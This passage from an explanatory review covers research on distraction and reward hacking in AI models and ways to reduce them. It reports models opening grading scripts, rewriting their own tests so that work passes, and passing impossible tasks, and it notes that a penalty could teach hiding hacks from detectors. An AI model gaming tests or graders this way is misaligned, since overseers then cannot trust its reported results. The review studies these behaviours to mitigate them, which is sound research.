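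Comparing high-ranked with low-ranked outcomes is like comparing high-paying with low-paying colours in studies of people, because the task stays the same and only the value changes. A more valued outcome neither improved the models' work nor noticeably disrupted it. But Zhou and Ackerman measured the models' stated preferences, which may be unrelated to what earned reward in training.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a closer link between stated motivation and behaviour in five older models, including GPT-4o. The models rated their motivation for about 1,300 tasks, and the ratings correlated with judged performance at 0.33 to 0.41. However, the tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion, so a rating may simply predict how well the model will do.

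Adding a sentence to an otherwise unchanged task is a better test. Telling the models that the work was futile or meaningless lowered their effort and performance. Promises and encouragement had mixed effects on the work itself. In four of the five models, the threat of losing money raised effort and performance more than the promise of earning it. A promise of money or a threat of punishment also made models more likely to pick one task over another. Incentives had a more consistent effect on which task a model chose than on how well it did the task.

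### Distraction or strategy?

In these studies, the closest sign that models divert processing from the request is the effort they spend on the grader. On tests designed to provoke this behaviour, o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, and in up to a third of samples they searched for or opened the grading script. The models could have spent those tokens and actions on the request. But a model that reads the grading script may still write a better program, and Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether the requested work suffered.

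A better test would use a scoring rule that no longer applies. Researchers could reward half the copies of a model for using a keyword often and the other half for writing short sentences. They would then ask every copy to describe a boot, noting that the shop used to count keywords but that a customer will read this description. If the keyword-trained copies used the keyword more than the others, and readers found their descriptions less useful, the old rule would still be affecting the work even though following it no longer earned a reward.

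That result could still come from a writing habit. To rule this out, the researchers could put the same note in front of a multiple-choice question, where the model can't repeat a keyword. If the note lowered the accuracy of the keyword-trained copies more than that of the others, the old rule would be drawing processing away from the question.

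## What reduces the bias?

Engineers can try to reduce the bias by changing the training tasks, the training signal, or the finished network. Only changes to the training signal address reward itself as a cause. The other methods can help whether a network learned to favour a feature from reward, demonstrations or predicting text. They are therefore more widely useful, but their success isn't evidence of where the bias came from.

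No study seems to have found a network that meets all four conditions for reward-driven attentional bias, so the results show only how well each method reduces distraction, shortcuts or reward hacking in general.

### Break the link in the training tasks

A feature gains priority because it repeatedly occurs with reward, so the obvious remedy is to train on tasks where the two don't always occur together. In one set of mazes, moving the cheese off its dish in about 1 per cent of training mazes was enough to stop most agents from chasing the dish.

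Beylier and colleagues tried a related change with a simulated human arm. A screen showed a colour, and the agent had four seconds to press the matching button out of four. The agent received a camera image and signals from the arm's joints and muscles. Because the buttons never moved, it could read the colour from the screen and press the right button from memory, and it relied more on the arm signals than on vision. The researchers then trained new agents while shifting the buttons randomly by 10 centimetres.

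After 50 million training steps, the agents with moving buttons attended more to the buttons. The gap between the group averages was 1.31 times the typical spread within a group, a measure called the effect size. The paper describes its test as paired, but separately trained agents have no natural pairs, and the reported p-value of 0.009 matches what an unpaired test on ten agents per group would give.

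The agents with fixed buttons averaged 76.4 and those with moving buttons averaged −4.5, with a wide spread of 12 points. The moving task is harder, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the second group had clearly not mastered it. The experiment shows that training tasks can redirect attention, but it doesn't show that this improved the agents' performance. Testing both groups with the buttons in new places would have been more informative. The agents had also been neglecting the buttons, which is the opposite of a reward-driven bias, where they attend to something they should neglect.

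For the robot arm, the equivalent would be to reward it for picking up blue cups, green balls and other named objects while red blocks lie nearby. This removes the advantage of going for red, whether the arm learned to do so from reward or by imitation. It also requires more varied training data and, as with the buttons, the task may take much longer to learn.

### Train on examples that contain distractors

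Engineers can also train a network on examples of how to respond when a distractor is present. Zhang and colleagues, who had inserted unrelated problems and commands into prompts, built a training set of such examples. They added distractors at varying positions in ordinary prompts and collected answers from three strong reasoning models. A language model then judged which answers were correct and unaffected by the distractors. The researchers dropped the prompts that every model had handled easily and checked the remaining answers further.

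They trained smaller models on the results in two ways. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce good answers, of which there were about 5,100. In preference training, it sees a good answer and a distracted answer to the same prompt, and learns to favour the good one. There were about 1,500 such pairs. The loss for each pair is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(g / g₀) − ln(d / d₀)])

Here g and d are the probabilities that the model gives to the good and the distracted answer, and g₀ and d₀ are the same probabilities before preference training. β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, g/g₀ and d/d₀ are both 1, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22 if the good answer becomes twice as likely and the distracted one half as likely.

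The researchers tested the models with competition mathematics, coding problems or logic puzzles in the middle of the prompt. These are the results for Qwen-3-8B before training and after both stages, with the distracted scores averaged over the three kinds of problem:

| Test | No distractor, before | No distractor, after | Distractor, before | Distractor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 84.0% | 82.1% | 4.5% | 57.8% |
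| Mathematics | 94.4% | 93.2% | 28.3% | 76.0% |
| Written constraints | 85.0% | 85.6% | 37.1% | 46.8% |
| Tool calls | 55.6% | 53.4% | 31.5% | 51.1% |
| Judging answers | 71.2% | 69.2% | 5.8% | 57.3% |

The gains were large, and performance without a distractor fell by at most about two points. The model still did much worse on knowledge questions with a distractor than without one.

Nearly all the improvement came from supervised training, which raised the distracted knowledge score to 55.8 per cent without any preference training. Preference training on its own raised it only from 4.5 to 4.9 per cent. This may be because the preference loss depends on how much the probabilities change. A model can reduce it by making the distracted answer less likely, or by doubling the chance of a good answer from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, without making good answers common. Preference training also used far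 fewer examples, so the comparison doesn't show that it is weak in general.

Results varied between models. A small DeepSeek model improved only from 30.2 to 39.0 per cent on distracted knowledge questions. On written constraints, the same model gained about two points, averaging 18.9 per cent across the three distractors. The paper gives its score as 56.6 per cent, a gain of 39.9 points, but that figure is the sum of the three scores.

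Another drawback was that Phi-4-mini-reasoning used more processing after both stages. Its responses to mathematics questions without a distractor grew from about 4,000 tokens to 13,000, while its accuracy stayed at 91.2 per cent.

The researchers drew the test distractors from the same sources as the training distractors and inserted both as blocks of hidden instructions. The models may have learned to recognise such blocks, so the tests do not establish whether they would also resist a mathematics problem that appears in a document with no request to solve it.

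### Reward the reasoning as well as the answer

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it without learning to ignore distractors. Suppose a question asks when a bridge opened, and the prompt contains one passage about that bridge and another about a similar one nearby. A model that memorized the date in earlier training gets full reward without using either passage, while a model that finds the right passage but makes a mistake in the last step gets none.

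Lee and colleagues designed rationale-aware reward to fix this. The model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information in a marked part of its reasoning. A second language model compares that text with the correct reference and gives an extra reward if they match. Training also keeps the ordinary outcome reward for the final answer.

They trained three models on questions with or without distractors and hints. The distractors were the same three kinds as in NoisyBench: random documents, unrelated chats and hard negatives. For comparison, they trained copies on the same data using either supervised learning or outcome reward alone, and they tried a special prompt with no training. The table gives the harmonic mean of the 11 test scores, recalculated from the individual scores.

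| Model and distractor | Untrained | Prompt | Supervised | Outcome reward | Outcome and rationale reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, chats | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negatives | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B, documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B, chats | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
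| DeepSeek 8B, hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, documents | 45.5 | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, chats | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

For Qwen3-4B with random documents and both rewards, the paper reports an average of 55.5, a gain of 55 per cent over the untrained model, but the 11 scores average 44.7, a gain of 25 per cent. The paper's other averages match the scores to within half a point.

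Adding the rationale reward beat outcome reward alone in all nine rows, though by less than two points in four of them. It also reduced the share of reasoning that followed a distractor during training. The rationale reward requires a known correct passage for every question and a judge to compare the text, so it can't be used for tasks where nobody knows in advance which part of the input matters.

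Outcome reward alone helped in eight of the nine rows, which suggests that reward training does not always make models easier to distract. When the training questions contain distractors, ignoring them helps the model earn the reward, so rewarding only the answer still encourages this. Part of the gain probably comes from better general skill, though. Qwen3-4B's score on competition mathematics with random documents rose from 18.7 to 27.7 per cent, and the researchers report that their method also helps without distractors.

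Supervised training worsened results in eight of the nine rows, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had found. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. The two studies also used different distractors and filtered their examples differently, so good results from one set of supervised examples may not carry over to another.

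### Take reward away from shortcuts

Training can also withhold reward when a model's activations show signs of a shortcut. Wu and Tang's small models learned to rewrite the tests for their own programs. Wu and Tang found a direction in the activations that separated these hacks from honest attempts, and used each attempt's score along this direction to change its reward.

The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. Before training compared each attempt with the group's average reward, Wu and Tang standardised the shortcut scores within the group, so that z measures how far an attempt's score lies above or below the average. If z was above zero, they replaced the reward with

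new reward = reward × [1 − α × σ(z)]

They set α to 2 and describe the change as a discount, but at this setting it is a penalty whenever z is positive, because σ(z) is then more than one half and the bracket is negative. A successful hack earned 3.5, and an honest program that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. If z is 1 for the hack, its new reward is 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6, so the honest failure now earns more than the hack.

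At an α of 1, the same hack would still earn about 0.9, more than the honest failure. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0 to 24.9 per cent when α rose from 1 to 2, and hardly changed after that.

Wu and Tang compared the method with a penalty based on an outside judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each attempt and decided whether it was a hack. They measured the hacking rate with the tests open to editing, and honest performance with the tests locked so that a hack could not raise the score.

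| Model | Training | Hacking rate | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Outside judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | Shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Tests locked in training | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No penalty | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Outside judge | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Shortcut score | 15.1% | 5.1% |
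| Llama-3.2-3B | Tests locked in training | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The penalty restored most of the honest performance, and two Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern. When the tests were locked during training, adding the penalty barely changed performance (15.2 against 15.0 per cent for Phi-4-mini). Locking the tests worked better than any penalty. Wu and Tang say that restricting permissions is generally simpler, and they gave the models access to the tests only to study hacking. A penalty is more useful where engineers can't close the loophole or don't know it exists.

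The method has two weaknesses. First, z is measured relative to the group, so if all 16 attempts are hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. Second, the penalty favours anything that lowers the score, including changes that hide the hacking from the detector. Wu and Tang found that the direction stayed almost the same in models trained without the penalty, but the risk arises in models trained with it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* recommends keeping such detectors out of training for this reason, and uses them only on finished models.

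### Correct the finished network

Correcting a network after training leaves its weights unchanged, along with whatever it learned from reward. An early example is the cheese vector that Mini and colleagues built for the mouse in the maze. They recorded the network's activations at one layer with the cheese in the maze and again without it, then subtracted the second set from the first. An activation of 3.2 with cheese and 0.4 without gives an entry of 2.8 in the vector.

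In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector as the mouse moved made it much less likely to head for the cheese. The mouse often behaved as if the network could not detect the cheese, and a vector from one maze sometimes worked in another. Adding the vector had no effect. The designers wanted the mouse to reach the cheese, though, and the same kind of subtraction had failed to reduce its attraction to the corner.

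Pathway-separated guidance does better because it corrects two effects at once. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied inserted problems, designed it for π0.5, the robot policy that often locates a moved object but reaches for its old position. The policy produces a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in small steps. At each step, it predicts a velocity v, which sets how the numbers should change. The method repeats the prediction twice, each time with one pathway cut:

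v_g = v − (prediction when the image cannot read the object's name)

v_d = v − (prediction when the movement cannot read the instruction)

v_g is the contribution of finding the object in the image. v_d is the contribution of going straight from the instruction to a movement, which tends to pull the arm to the old place. The corrected velocity is

new v = v + a × v_g − b × v_d

with a = 5 and b = 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old place is to the left (negative) and the moved object is to the right (positive). The policy predicts −0.4. With the image pathway cut it predicts −0.6, so v_g is +0.2. With the direct pathway cut it predicts −0.1, so v_d is −0.3. The corrected velocity is −0.4 + 1.0 + 0.3 = +0.9, and the arm now moves towards the object.

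In 500 attempts at tasks where objects had swapped places, the arm reached the requested object 52.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.0 per cent. Task success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. The arm reached the milk carton in 46 of 50 attempts, up from none.

Another method, CAG, strengthens the whole instruction instead of treating its two effects separately. It raised the reach rate to only 26.6 per cent, and for a can of soup, reaches fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. Amplifying an instruction that leads a robot to the wrong place can make performance worse.

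On the original tasks, where every object is in its usual place, pathway-separated guidance lowered success from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. It also needs three predictions at each step instead of one. The researchers chose a and b using tasks that overlapped with the final test, so the reported gains may be slightly overstated.

The method did not help with the barbecue sauce because it can only amplify information that the policy already has. For objects moved more than 30 centimetres, the arm reached the target in half the attempts, compared with 81 per cent when the researchers supplied the true direction to the object.

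Similar corrections can reduce reward hacking in language models. The researchers behind *Mitigating Reward Hacking* worked with Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks that no honest program could pass. They tested several directions in the activations and two ways of using them. One way adds a fixed amount along the direction at every token the model writes while reasoning. The other, called capping, acts only when the activations go too far:

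new h = h − max(0, p − τ) × u

Here h is the activation, u is the hacking direction, p is how far h extends along u, and τ is a threshold. With τ = 4, an activation that extends 7 units along u loses 3 of them, and one that extends 2 units stays the same. Most of the model's reasoning is therefore unaffected.

The unmodified model hacked 27 per cent of the impossible tasks and solved 75 per cent of the ordinary ones. Capping reduced hacking to 3 per cent or less without a significant loss on ordinary tasks. The best result came from adding a direction that the researchers had optimised to make 108 hacking passages less likely and short honest statements more likely. This cut hacking to zero, and the model solved 82 per cent of the ordinary tasks. These figures come from one model. The directions also reduced hacking on questions unrelated to programming, although the researchers had to reset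 the thresholds first.

Changing attention weights directly has worked less well, as Dangal and Shakya's experiments with small language models showed. π0.5 also became better at reaching while its attention to the object barely changed. Adjusting a network until its attention looks right may therefore not change its behaviour.

### Tell the model what to ignore

The easiest remedy is a more strongly worded instruction. In the two-item example, wording that added 6 to green's score instead of 4 would cut red's share from 27 to about 5 per cent. But the instruction would not change red's learned score, so the distraction would return without the stronger wording.

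Lee and colleagues tested a prompt designed to help models find information in long documents, but it mostly changed average scores by two points or less, as the table above shows. The one large improvement, from 6.3 to 14.4, came mainly from a single tool-use test, where a rise from 0.8 to 3.5 per cent pulled up the harmonic mean. Methods that use a language model to rewrite or organise the prompt also brought only small gains. They removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information the model needed.

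Prompts work much better against reward hacking. Adding a list of principles against hacking to the prompt cut Qwen3.5-27B's hacking from 27 to 2 per cent, nearly as much as the best change to its activations. Strict wording had a similar effect on GPT-5 in *ImpossibleBench*. Prompts may work better here because a model that could cheat by rewriting a test can usually identify that option as the hack, so an instruction can be enough to stop it. A model given a misleading passage first has to detect that the passage is misleading, and telling it to ignore irrelevant text doesn't help with that.

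The researchers who tested the list of principles expect its effect to fade in long tasks, where software may shorten earlier text to save space or other agents may give conflicting instructions. They also warn that a hostile prompt could undo most of the benefit.

Naming the distractor, as in "Ignore the mathematics problem", may itself distract the model because of the contextual entrainment that Niu and colleagues found. Engineers could test this by comparing that wording with one that names only the requested task, such as "Translate every sentence in the document", and counting how often the model starts solving the problem under each.
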